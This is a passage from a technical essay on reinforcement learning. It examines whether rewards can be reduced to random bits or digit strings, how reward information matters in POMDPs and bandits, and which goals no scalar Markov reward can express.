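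No other single bit could do better. An agent with a fixed rule presses one button after a 0 and one after a 1, so it uses at most two of the three buttons and loses whenever a button it never presses is the right one. Letting the agent or the bit depend on coin tosses only averages over such rules, so it can't beat the best of them.

The loss grows with the number of buttons. If there are *n* equally likely first rewards and a winning button for each, the best possible chance with one bit is 2/*n*, so an agent facing 100 buttons would win at most 2% of the time instead of always. Catt suggests, as future work, proving that an agent close to optimal with bits is also close to optimal in the original environment. This cannot hold for single bits in all environments, because no agent that sees only the bit comes close to the original optimum in this game. It might still hold for narrower classes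 of environments.

### The loss is the value of the withheld information

The agent with the random bit loses a third of its games because it knows less. Its goal is unchanged, as one can show for any environment.

Suppose the environment continues to run on the true rewards, and only the agent's reward channel carries random bits. Let $r_i$ be the true reward at step *i* and $b_i$ the bit that the agent receives. Given $r_i$, the average bit is $r_i$, whatever has happened before. Averaging over everything that might happen gives

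$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-1} b_i\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[b_i \mid r_i]\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-1} r_i\right]$$

Every policy that sees only actions, observations and bits therefore has the same starting value whether its score is counted in bits or in true rewards. This holds however the environment responds to past rewards, and even if the policy responds to past bits. The result is consistent with the earlier example of the two levers, because the agent there reacted to rewards in one case and to bits in the other, while here it reacts to bits in both.

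Random bits therefore rank these policies correctly, but the agent can no longer use a policy that depends on the rewards themselves. In the button game with γ = 0.9, the best policy for an agent that sees the reward has a starting value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, and the best policy for an agent that sees only the bit has a starting value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1.1. The difference of 0.3 is the value of the withheld information. This value can never be negative, because an agent that sees the reward can generate the random bit itself and follow the same policy as an agent that sees only the bit.

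The same reasoning applies to any hidden information. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) treats a POMDP as an MDP in which the agent may only use strategies based on what it observes. In one of its examples, the agent moves along a line of positions with the goal in the middle, and can see how far away the goal is but not in which direction. Restricting the agent's strategies cannot improve the best result, but leaves it unchanged if some strategy that is optimal with full sight uses only what the agent can see. This is why binarisation does not worsen the best result in Catt's example, where even a policy that ignores all rewards is optimal.

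The averaging argument also explains what happens to values after the first step. If the three first rewards in Catt's example are equally likely and γ = 0.9, the expected return is 8.89 after a bit of 0 and 4.44 after a bit of 1. Neither number appears in the table above, so the values are wrong at all three original histories. They are still the best possible forecasts given only the bit, and their average, 6.67, equals that of the original three values.

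These calculations assume that the environment's behavior depends on its true past rewards. Catt's formula for the rounded environment, if applied literally, instead computes the next probabilities from a history in which bits have replaced the rewards. In the button game, a first reward of 1/2 that becomes a 1 would make the right button win, as if the true reward had been 1. An agent that presses left after a 0 and right after a 1 would then always win, with a starting value of 1.4. If the winning button depends on the true reward, the same agent has a value of only 1.1. The two versions agree in a reward-independent environment, but here the formula would show no loss.

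A small difference between rewards may carry the useful information, as in the earlier game with two doors. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, argues that rounding all rewards down to a grid with steps of size ε changes a problem only by an amount of order ε. This is reasonable for the total reward of a fixed course of action, but it can fail when the agent relies on the rewards for information. Suppose the first reward in the button game is 0.501, 0.502 or 0.503. Rounding down to the nearest hundredth turns all three into 0.50, and the agent's chance of winning falls from 1 to 1/3.

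Random rounding does little better here. Each reward produces a 1 about half the time, and the agent wins with probability 0.334. With a threshold of 0.502, the agent can still win two thirds of the time. One well-chosen bit can therefore be more useful than a number with a hundred levels, if the designer knows in advance which difference matters.

### Why the guarantee does not cover every POMDP

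The button game is a POMDP, since the agent cannot see which button will pay, and it shows why Catt's claim that all POMDPs are reward-independent is too broad. The stated ground for the claim is that their transition probabilities depend only on previous observations and actions. The definition of a POMDP in the same chapter, which comes from Majeed, does not support this. It gives the probability of the next observation and reward as

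$$\mu(o'r' \mid ha) = \sum_{s'} \mu_O(o'r' \mid s') \sum_{s} \mu_T(s' \mid sa)\,\chi(s \mid h)$$

Here χ(*s* | *h*) is the probability that the hidden state is *s* after the history *h*. The transition probabilities $\mu_T$ then determine the new state *s*′, which produces an observation and a reward according to $\mu_O$. Majeed writes the formula for a general "percept", which may or may not include the reward. Catt includes the reward, so the history contains rewards and χ can depend on them.

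In the button game, the machine's first move puts it into one of three hidden states, one for each button that might be rewarded. All three states produce the same blank observation, but each produces a different reward. After a reward of 1/2, χ gives the "middle button" state a probability of 1, so pressing the middle button is certain to be rewarded. After a reward of 0, pressing that button is certain not to be rewarded. The actions and observations are the same in both cases, so the probability of a future reward depends on the past reward.

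It is true that the hidden state moves without regard to past rewards, which may be what Catt had in mind. But reward independence concerns predictions from the visible history, and a past reward can be evidence about where the hidden state is. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state *s*′ is

$$\chi(s' \mid hao'r') = \frac{\mu_O(o'r' \mid s')\,p(s')}{\sum_{x} \mu_O(o'r' \mid x)\,p(x)}, \qquad p(s') = \sum_{s}\mu_T(s' \mid sa)\,\chi(s \mid h)$$

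The reward drops out of this fraction if, given *o*′, the probability of *r*′ is the same for every hidden state. Then $\mu_O(o'r' \mid s') = \mu_O(o' \mid s')\,f(r' \mid o')$, and the factor *f* cancels. Catt's claim is correct under this condition, which is sufficient but not strictly necessary, since the claim also holds when the reward reveals only facts about the hidden state that have no effect on the future.

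Some work on POMDPs satisfies the condition by assumption. In *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025), the reward is a known function of the observation, so the agent could work out the reward from the observation. More often the reward depends on the hidden state, and papers differ on whether the agent sees the reward. In *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021), the agent does not know what reward it has received, because it does not know the state. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) describes an agent that receives its reward at every step but updates its beliefs about the state only from its actions and observations.

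Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, defend the convention that agents do not observe their rewards. They regard a reward as a device for ranking behaviours, whereas states and observations are part of the environment. They add that rewards are often available during training but not after deployment.

Under this convention, where histories contain only actions and observations and policies use nothing else, a slightly different form of Catt's conclusion holds for all POMDPs. Random rounding preserves a policy's value at every such history, by the same averaging argument as before. In the button game, an agent of this kind wins a third of the time with or without rounding, because it never uses the information in the rewards.

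However, an agent that ignores rewards it could have seen can do worse. In *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Izadi and Precup (2005) changed the usual belief update to include rewards. They tested it on several standard POMDPs, with both exact and approximate planning methods, and reported that it can lead to better solutions and find them faster. Rewards therefore contain useful extra evidence in at least some standard test problems, not only in examples made up for the purpose.

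Baisero and Amato describe a problem in which the reward depends on something the agent never observes. An agent moves back and forth along a corridor of five cells, earning one reward for picking up a load at one end and another for dropping it at the other. It can see whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying anything. Two situations that differ only in the load lead to the same future observations but different rewards. If the agent starts without knowing whether it has a load, a reward at the unloading end is its only evidence that it had one. That evidence is of little use in this task, because the agent is empty after unloading either way. It would matter much more if the initial load also determined which of two doors held a prize, because the agent could use the reward to choose the right door.

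### Copying the reward into the observation

Catt briefly mentions a way around the problem: the environment can include the reward in the observation, which binarisation does not change. In the button game, the agent would then observe the number 1/2 and separately receive a random bit as its reward. It would know to press the middle button and would always win. The same change makes any environment reward-independent, since past observations now contain everything that past rewards could reveal. The three histories that caused the problem remain distinct, and the theorem on random rounding applies in full.

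This preserves the theorem but gives up much of what binarisation was supposed to achieve. Somebody still has to produce the number, and the agent still receives it, so the agent's input is one bit longer instead of simpler. If the designer is using bits because a checker can only accept or reject an answer, there is no number to copy. Using the bit to define the goal and the observation to supply the information is most useful when the observation contains the reward anyway, or when a learning algorithm accepts only binary rewards but can handle richer observations.

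Showing rewards to the agent can also change the problem it has to solve. Some earlier researchers included rewards in the observed history of predictive state representations, which are models that use predictions of future observations instead of a hidden state. Baisero and Amato object that the agent can then use its rewards to infer the hidden state, which standard POMDPs do not generally allow. This matters if the rewards are later hidden. An agent trained on the button game with visible rewards would win every game while it could see them, but would again win only a third of its games once it could not.

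The observation does not always need to include the exact reward. The online shop from the first section had a supplier who raised prices after every profitable day. If the future depends only on whether past days were profitable, not on how much they earned, a single yes-or-no observation ("yesterday was profitable") is enough to make the environment reward-independent, and the profit itself can still become a random bit. In the button game, the agent can always win if it sees the reward bit and a second bit that shows whether the first reward was 1/2. If so, it presses the middle button. Otherwise the reward was 0 or 1, which random rounding leaves unchanged, so the reward bit identifies the correct button.

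## The case for sending a reward as several bits

In the game with three buttons, an agent that receives a single bit wins at most two thirds of the time, because one bit cannot distinguish three rewards. If the machine sends two bits before the agent has to press a button, the agent always wins, because two binary digits can represent all three possible first rewards: 0 as 0.0, 1/2 as 0.1 and 1 as 1.0. The two bits are digits of one number, not separate rewards for separate goals.

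Catt's serial scheme sends the reward as several bits in any environment with rewards between 0 and 1. A device between the agent and the environment passes each observation to the agent with the first of the reward's *d* binary digits. It then repeats the observation for *d* − 1 steps, delivering one of the remaining digits at each step. The agent's actions have no effect during these steps.

### Why the digits need unequal weights

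An agent that adds up its rewards with equal weight can rank these digit strings wrongly. The digits of 100 sum to 1 and those of 011 sum to 2, although 100 is the larger number. Ordinary discounting does not solve the problem. With a discount factor *g* per step, 011 is worth *g* + *g*², which is more than 1 whenever *g* is above about 0.618. This threshold falls as the strings get longer, and only a factor of 1/2 or less ranks strings of every length correctly.

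Catt considers requiring each step to count at least twice as much as the next, but objects that the agent would then not plan far ahead. With eight bits per reward, each step of the original problem would count at least 256 times as much as the next.

Catt's repair halves the weights only within a reward and applies the original discount between rewards. If *n* counts the steps of the original problem and *m* the digits already sent for the current reward, the weight at step *t* = *dn* + *m* is

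$$\gamma'(t) = \gamma(n)\cdot 2^{-m}, \qquad 0 \le m < d$$

where γ(*n*) is the original weight of step *n*. The digits 100 are now worth 1, and 011 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75, so the larger number wins. These totals treat the first digit as standing before the binary point. If the device sends only the digits after the point, as in the earlier example of 0.6, every value doubles, which changes no ranking.

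The new weights do not always fall over time. With three digits and an original discount factor of 0.9, they run 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.9, 0.45, 0.225, 0.81 and so on, rising at the start of each new reward. The original discount factor would have to be 0.25 or less to prevent this. Catt calls these rises unfortunate but points out that the weights still have a finite sum, so values remain well defined.

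The jumps could still cause trouble in practice. Many learning algorithms assume a constant discount factor, but here the factor would cycle through 0.5, 0.5 and 3.6. An algorithm that estimates values one step at a time would multiply its errors by 3.6 at every third step. With eight digits, the multiplier would be 115. The factors over a whole reward still multiply to 0.9, so an algorithm that updates its estimates once per reward would avoid the problem.

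A designer could also weight all the digits of a reward equally and repeat the more significant ones. With three digits, the first would be sent four times, the second twice and the third once, so the string 100 would earn 4 and 011 would earn 3. But this takes seven steps instead of three, and eight digits would take 255.

### What the serial scheme preserves, and what it costs

With the repaired weights, Catt proves that a policy keeps its exact value if it ignores what happened during decoding:

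$$\hat{V}^{\pi}_{\hat{\mu}}(h) = V^{\pi}_{\mu}(\psi(h))$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the environment that sends digits, $\hat{V}$ is the value under the new weights, and ψ turns a history of complete digit strings back into an original history. The condition is that whenever an action counts, the policy chooses as it would given the original history. Its choice may depend on the decoded rewards, but not on the actions it took while the digits were arriving.

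The theorem on random rounding required that neither the environment nor the policy react to past rewards. When each reward is sent as several bits, both may react to past rewards, because the bits preserve them. The three histories that no single-bit scheme could distinguish now end in 00, 01 and 10, so each can have its own value.

Catt concedes that the condition on the policy is "quite strong" but found it difficult to relax. The condition does not lower the best achievable value, because idle actions reveal nothing about the environment. An agent could use them as coin tosses or as notes to itself, but a policy that does so cannot beat the best policy that ignores them. An agent that is still learning may find the condition harder to meet. With four actions and eight digits, there are 16,384 possible sequences of idle actions after every real one, and an agent that treats each history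 as a new situation would have to learn that the differences between them don't matter.

The idle steps also make the problem *d* times longer. If each reward took eight digits, a planner that looks 40 steps ahead would cover only five steps of the original problem. Catt mentions that the single bit has the advantage of adding no steps.

Finally, sending a fixed number of binary digits means rounding the reward. Keeping eight digits after the point changes each reward by at most 1/256, but that can still make different rewards identical. In the version of the button game where the first reward was 0.501, 0.502 or 0.503, the agent needs ten digits to distinguish all three, since 0.502 and 0.503 have the same first nine.

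### Splitting actions into bits

Designers can split actions as well as rewards. Majeed and Hutter (2020), in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, replace one choice among many actions with a series of yes-or-no choices. An agent with four actions first chooses a pair and then an action from that pair. The environment does nothing and the reward is 0 until the agent has made the last choice.

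This scheme needs no uneven weights because only the last choice in each series earns a reward. If an action takes *d* choices, Majeed and Hutter use a constant discount factor of λ = γ<sup>1/*d*</sup> per choice, which multiplies to γ over the whole action. The reward arrives *d* − 1 choices after the series begins, so each value at the start of a series is λ<sup>*d*−1</sup> times the original value. A policy within λ<sup>*d*−1</sup>ε of the optimum in the split problem is therefore within ε of the optimum in the original. With γ = 0.9 and eight choices per action, the factor is about 0.91, so a policy within 0.091 of the optimum in the split problem is within 0.1 of it in the original.

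Majeed and Hutter's scheme lengthens the horizon but lowers the upper bound on the number of states needed. They apply it to a method that groups histories into a limited number of states, which could grow exponentially with the number of actions. For 16 actions, γ = 0.9 and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the earlier upper bound is about 7 × 10<sup>68</sup> states, while their bound for binary choices is about 8 × 10<sup>12</sup>. That is still far too many states to list, but both figures are worst-case bounds that cover any environment.

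If the original problem is an MDP, the designer can keep the split problem an MDP by adding the choices made so far to the observation. With four actions, this triples the number of states. Serial rewards would need a similar addition, since the agent cannot tell from a repeated observation which digit comes next.

The button game ruled out a general near-optimality result of this kind for single-bit rewards, but for serial bits a simple bound follows from Catt's theorem above. Suppose the *d* digits after the point are enough to distinguish all possible rewards. Rounding down then lowers the value of every policy by at most 2<sup>−*d*</sup>/(1 − γ). A policy within ε of the optimum for the rounded rewards is therefore within

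$$\varepsilon + \frac{2^{-d}}{1-\gamma}$$

of the optimum for the original ones, with both values on the original scale. For eight digits and γ = 0.9, the extra term is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 10.

### How many bits a bandit learner needs

The serial scheme sends every digit of every reward, whether or not the agent needs it. Researchers who study bandits have asked how few bits a learner needs, because if small sensors or robots pull the arms and report the rewards by radio, sending each bit uses power. The learner's regret still depends on the true rewards, so the bits have to inform the learner but don't have to define its goal.

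Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2021), in *Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication*, assume that the devices have no memory, because they may join and leave at any time. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a device can report each one by randomly rounding it to a single bit. The bit's variance is at most 1/4, so a standard bandit algorithm with *k* arms and *n* pulls keeps a regret bound of order √(*nk* log *n*), the same as with full rewards.

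Random rounding works badly if the possible range of rewards is much wider than their noise. Suppose rewards can lie anywhere between -100 and 100, but each arm's rewards typically stay within about 1 of its average. Rounding reports every reward as either -100 or 100, so an arm whose reward is always 0 is reported as each value about half the time. The bound on regret becomes about a hundred times larger.

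Hanna and colleagues' own scheme, QuBan, rounds more finely around the reward the learner expects. Before each pull, the learner broadcasts an estimate of the reward, such as the arm's average so far. If the estimate is 50.3 and the noise level is 1, the device measures the reward from 50. A reward of 51.4 is 1.4 above that, so the device reports 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, which averages to 1.4. Codes are longer for values further from the estimate. The scheme measures from 50 instead of 50.3 so that the rounding points are always whole numbers. Otherwise the rounding error would depend on past rewards, and the usual proofs about bandit algorithms would not hold.

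With QuBan at this setting, an algorithm's regret is at most 1.5 times its original bound, provided the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The devices send about 3.4 bits per reward on average in the long run. Hanna and colleagues also prove that at least 2.2 bits are sometimes necessary if the devices have no memory, the average regret per pull shrinks to zero, and the rounding errors stay small relative to the noise. They prove that small rounding errors are enough to guarantee the factor of 1.5, but not that they are necessary, so a cruder scheme might achieve the same regret with fewer bits. Neither bit count includes the learner's broadcasts, because the learner is assumed to have plenty of power.

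### Bits that depend on earlier rewards

Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020), in *One-bit feedback is sufficient for upper confidence bound policies*, use exactly one bit per pull, but they place a device with memory at each arm. The device reports the arm's average reward so far, sending it one bit at a time over several pulls. For example, if an arm's first four rewards are 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, the average after those pulls is 0.65.

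| Pulls used to send | Average reported | Digits | Learner's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 01 | 0.50 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.65 | 10 | 0.75 |

The digits show which half or quarter of the range contains the average, and the learner takes the upper end of that part as its estimate. The next four reports have three digits each, the eight after that have four, and so on, so the length grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls. Longer reports are more precise, but the learner has to wait longer for them, possibly while pulling a bad arm. Logarithmic growth is enough to keep up with the growing precision of the average. After 10,000 pulls of an arm, the reports have eleven digits and a rounding error below 0.0005, while the average could still easily be off by several thousandths because of noise in the rewards.

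The learner uses these estimates in an upper confidence bound policy, which adds a bonus to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the learner collects more rewards from an arm, so the learner still tries arms it knows little about. Vial and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such policies and rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio of the regret with one-bit reports to the regret with full rewards is at most 1 in the limit. In simulations with five arms and 10,000 pulls, the two regrets stayed close throughout. The choice of policy mattered more than the precision of the rewards, as KL-UCB with one-bit reports had significantly less regret than the simpler UCB1 with full rewards.

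The limit by itself is weak evidence that memory helps. For UCB1 and KL-UCB, the long-run regret depends only on the arms' average rewards. Rounding each reward at random preserves those averages, so a device without memory can reach the same limit.

Memory helps when the rewards are much less noisy than the coin tosses. If an arm's reward is always exactly 0.6, a fixed threshold produces the same bit at every pull, and the learner gains nothing after the first. A hundred coin tosses that each come up 1 with probability 0.6 are more useful, but they still leave a typical error of about 0.05. A device with a memory could instead send the first hundred binary digits of 0.6, which leave an error of at most 2<sup>−100</sup>. A bit never carries more than one bit of information in any of these schemes, but coin tosses for the same reward largely repeat one another, whereas each new digit halves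 the remaining uncertainty. The advantage shrinks if the rewards are noisy, because the later digits of their average describe mostly noise.

Memory cannot help the agent in the original button game, because that agent must act after receiving a single bit. The coded reports also could not serve as rewards. A four-digit report encodes an average of 0.5 as 0111 and an average of 0.55 as 1000, so an agent that tried to collect as many ones as possible would prefer the arm with the lower average.

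The learner can also supply the memory by choosing each question in light of earlier answers. Lau and Scarlett (2026), in *Order-Optimal Sequential 1-Bit Mean Estimation in General Tail Regimes*, study the simpler task of estimating one average from yes-or-no answers. For each new sample, the learner picks a threshold and hears only whether the sample exceeds it, much as a seller learns whether a buyer will pay a given price. If the average lies between -λ and λ and the noise has size σ, their method first narrows down the location with a binary search and then refines the estimate. To get within ε of the average with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs a number of samples of order

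$$\log\frac{\lambda}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

if extreme values are somewhat rarer than a finite variance alone would ensure. The second term is what a learner would need even if it saw the samples in full. If the learner has to fix all its thresholds in advance, the number of samples is at least of order (λσ/ε²) log(1/δ) in the worst case. With λ = 1,000 and σ = 1, that is about a thousand times the second term, whereas the binary search adds only a handful of questions. Random rounding belongs with the fixed thresholds, since its random threshold does not depend on earlier answers.

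It is not known whether a learner must base its questions on earlier answers to do this well. The lower bound applies to fixed questions about whether a sample lies above a threshold or within an interval, but fixed questions can be more complicated, such as whether the sample's fifth binary digit is a 1. Lau and Scarlett (2026) report in *Open Problem* that with such questions one adjustment to the plan is enough, made after the learner has roughly located the average.

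## The case that the limit lies in scalar reward, not in the number of bits

The schemes so far all start from a numerical reward that a designer has written down. For some goals she cannot write one, however many digits she uses. Suppose a robot looks after a patient who needs exactly one pill a day. It visits every morning and evening, sees only which of the two it is, and either gives a pill or withholds it. The patient can take the pill at either visit, but two pills or none would be harmful.

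### One pill a day

A Markov reward depends only on the current step, which here means the time of day and the robot's action. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the rewards for giving and withholding a pill in the morning, and $e_1$ and $e_0$ the same for the evening. With a discount factor of γ per visit, the four possible routines earn the following each day:

| Routine | Reward per day |
| --- | --- |
| Morning only | $m_1 + \gamma e_0$ |
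| Evening only | $m_0 + \gamma e_1$ |
| Both | $m_1 + \gamma e_1$ |
| Neither | $m_0 + \gamma e_0$ |

The first two rows have the same sum as the last two, whatever the four numbers are, so the two right routines cannot both rank above both wrong ones. The designer could make one right routine optimal by giving a reward of 1 for a pill in the morning and 1 for withholding it in the evening. The evening-only routine would then get a total reward of 0 and rank below both a double dose and no pills at all.

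The pill task is a version of an example by Abel and colleagues, who compare it to the logical operation XOR, "one or the other but not both". They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. With an ordering of trajectories, a designer can ask an agent to arrive safely at the goal in under 30 steps or, failing that, to reach an intermediate target in under 20. Each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express, and the pill task can serve as an example for all three.

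Scalar reward can fail in a milder way when the task is a set of acceptable policies. If the patient needs at least one pill a day, a reward of 1 per pill correctly ranks the routine without pills last. But it also ranks two pills above one, and no Markov reward can make the three acceptable routines equally good while keeping the fourth below them.

The pill task fails even if the acceptable routines may differ in value, and the reason applies to many other tasks. Any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, with each change an improvement. So if a reward ranks all acceptable policies above all others, a series of single changes must connect any two acceptable policies without passing through an unacceptable one. The two correct routines differ at both visits, so changing one into the other a visit at a time means passing through a double dose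 or no pills. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for the same reason.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets were inexpressible, and the inexpressible share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble the tasks people want done, so this share is a poor guide to how often a designer would run into the problem.

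### Five conditions on a preference

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference between lotteries over histories can be expressed as a Markov reward if and only if it meets five conditions. The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the designer either prefers one or judges them equally good. She violates it if she cannot say whether a just outcome is better or worse than a merciful one, and does not consider them equally good either.

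Transitivity rules out cycles, but a goal set by majority vote can contain one. If three voters rank three plans as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one never changes which is better. A goal that limits an average can violate this. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible while breaking at most one cup a day on average. Working slowly means 6 deliveries and 1 broken cup a day, and working fast means 10 deliveries and 2 broken cups. Working fast exceeds the limit, so working slowly is better. If a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot works at all, working fast averages 5 deliveries and 1 broken cup, and working slowly averages 3 deliveries and half a broken cup. Working fast is then better, because both options stay within the limit.

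Continuity requires that if the designer prefers ten safe deliveries to one, and one safe delivery to an injury, then she must find some gamble between ten safe deliveries and an injury exactly as good as one safe delivery. A designer who gives safety absolute priority rejects every such gamble, however small the risk of injury, so her preferences violate continuity.

The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues introduce, concerns time. Together with the other four it gives every history a utility *u* of the form

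$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where *t* is the first step (an observation and an action), *h* is everything that follows, and γ(*t*) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. The first step can shrink the difference between two continuations or erase it, but never reverse it. The pill task violates this condition, because a pill in the evening is better than none if the robot withheld one in the morning, and worse if it gave one.

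A preference that meets only the first four conditions can still be expressed as a reward, but that reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the amount by which the step changes the utility of the history so far, and computing it can require a complete memory of the past.

Some of these conditions are much more reasonable to violate than others. A designer with circular preferences should probably revise them, but it is reasonable to want a patient to get one pill a day, even though that also violates a condition.

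### Checking whether a reward exists

If the environment is finite and the designer knows how it works, she can find out whether her task has a Markov reward. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm for each of their three kinds of task. For the two kinds that concern policies, the algorithm first computes how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the corresponding frequency. Requiring one policy to have a higher value than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming then either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

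The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With ten states and four actions, there are about a million deterministic policies, but the algorithm for a set of acceptable policies only has to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state. Each acceptable policy has 30 such neighbours.

The algorithms need rewards that can take any value. If the reward for each outcome must be fixed at 0 or 1, Abel and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some choice of bits satisfies a given list of comparisons between policies, which means that no known method solves all such problems efficiently. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward problem, with the bit for each outcome standing for "true" or "false". An action that leads to one of three outcomes with equal probability beats a guaranteed reward of 0 only if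 at least one of the three is "true", so a list of comparisons can encode the rules of the puzzle.

Random bits avoid this difficulty. The probability of a 1 can be any number between 0 and 1, so the designer can use linear programming to find these probabilities directly.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including randomised ones. They point out that a reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal, but that training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum, so the ranking of the other policies matters.

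Their first result concerns agents with several objectives, each with its own reward. Suppose a robot delivers parcels to two villages, and the designer cares about the average number of deliveries to whichever village gets fewer. Serving only the north gives averages of 10 and 0, serving only the south gives 0 and 10, and choosing a village by coin toss each day gives 5 and 5, so the designer prefers the coin toss. If the robot's reward is instead the sum of its deliveries, all three policies earn an average of 10. If the sum gives one village's deliveries more weight, the robot earns the most by serving only that village.

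Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward reproduces a ranking of policies based on several expected returns, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Apart from degenerate cases, this means that no Markov reward, binary or not, can express the goal of maximising whichever objective has the lowest return, giving one objective absolute priority, maximising the number of objectives that reach a target, or maximising one objective subject to a minimum for another.

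The second result concerns risk. Many people would prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this preference with a utility that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward cannot describe it when γ is at least 0.5, because if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, one return must be a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant.

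Whether an agent should take a gamble can depend on what it has already earned. With a square-root utility, an agent that has nothing should prefer a sure 4 to an even chance of 10 or 0, because the expected utilities are 2 and 1.58. An agent that already has 100 should take the gamble, because its expected utility is 10.24, compared with 10.20 for the sure 4. The reward for the current step is the same in both cases unless the state includes the agent's earnings. In some environments it does, for example when only one route leads to each state, so that the state already records the past. Skalse and Abate accept that their result does not hold there.

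Even rewards that depend on the whole history cannot represent some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that wants a high average return with little variance. It receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If variance counts heavily enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth condition and suggest enlarging the state, which can make this policy optimal. But the goal also violates independence. Suppose the score is the average minus three times the variance, so a sure 2 beats a sure 1. If each is mixed with an equal chance of 1, the first becomes an even chance of 2 or 1, which scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, while the second is still a sure 1, which scores 1. The preference has reversed, so no expected reward of any kind can reproduce the full ranking.

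Skalse and Abate's third result is about tasks they call modal, which concern what could happen, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent doesn't have to go back, but it must not enter a place from which it couldn't. In a known environment, the designer can list all such places and penalise them. But no single reward expresses the task in every environment, because the list depends on how the environment works. Skalse and Abate object that making the list takes the kind of knowledge that reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary. This limit seems to me weaker than the one in the pill task.

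 A suitable reward does exist in each environment, and the designer may only lack the knowledge to write it.

### What carries over to bits

None of these limits depends on how many values a reward can take. In a finite MDP that never ends, rescaling rewards and randomly rounding them to 0 or 1 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so random bits can express the same rankings as numerical Markov rewards. Replacing the four rewards in the pill task with four probabilities of receiving a 1 still leaves the two right routines with the same average value as the two wrong ones.

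Two separate one-bit rewards can express a goal that a single reward cannot, even one with infinitely many digits. In the village example, the robot could receive two random bits a day, one for each village. Each bit would be 1 with a probability of a tenth of that village's deliveries. The average of each bit then measures how well its village does, so an agent that maximises the smaller average pursues the right goal. Serial bits would not work, because the agent adds them up as digits of one number.

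### Weighted sums or vector rewards

Researchers have openly disputed since 2021 whether agents need more than one reward channel. That year, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising reward could account for all the abilities of natural and artificial intelligence. They accepted that an agent may have several objectives, but held that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as risk-averse utilities. They regarded methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

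In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) responded that an agent should receive a vector, with one number for each objective. They argue that vector reward is the more general form, since a single number is a vector of length one. They also note that some good compromises are not optimal under any weighting of the objectives. Suppose the delivery robot must serve both villages every day, and can manage 4 deliveries to each. A coin toss no longer helps, so this is the best it can do. But with positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the compromise earns $4(w_1 + w_2)$, while serving only the village with the larger weight earns at least $5(w_1 + w_2)$.

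They also argue that an agent that keeps separate estimates for each objective can adjust at once when the designer changes her priorities, whereas an agent that has seen only the weighted sum has to learn again from new rewards. This is a good reason to show the agent a vector, but it concerns the information the reward provides and would apply even if a weighted sum expressed the goal perfectly.

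Vamplew and colleagues are right about weighted sums, and Skalse and Abate's first theorem makes the point precise. But this does not settle the dispute, because a single number need not be a weighted sum. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", and they describe another way to reduce two objectives to one number. Suppose an agent should maximise one objective provided that another reaches a certain level by the end of the episode. Someone outside the agent can track both totals and give no reward until the end, then give a single number. Giving reward earlier could go wrong, since a total that has reached the level may fall below it again. They see the need for this arrangement as a drawback of scalar rewards, but it also removes many of the limits above, because the final number can depend on everything that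 happened.

### Bits awarded on whole histories

The final payment can also be a bit, as in the earlier example of the two parcels. Suppose a game has two rounds. In the first, the agent receives 0 or 2 points with equal probability, whatever it does. In the second, a safe move earns 2 points, and a risky move earns 4 points with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The agent wins if its total is at least 4. Its chance of winning depends on both rounds:

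| Points in round 1 | Safe move | Risky move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
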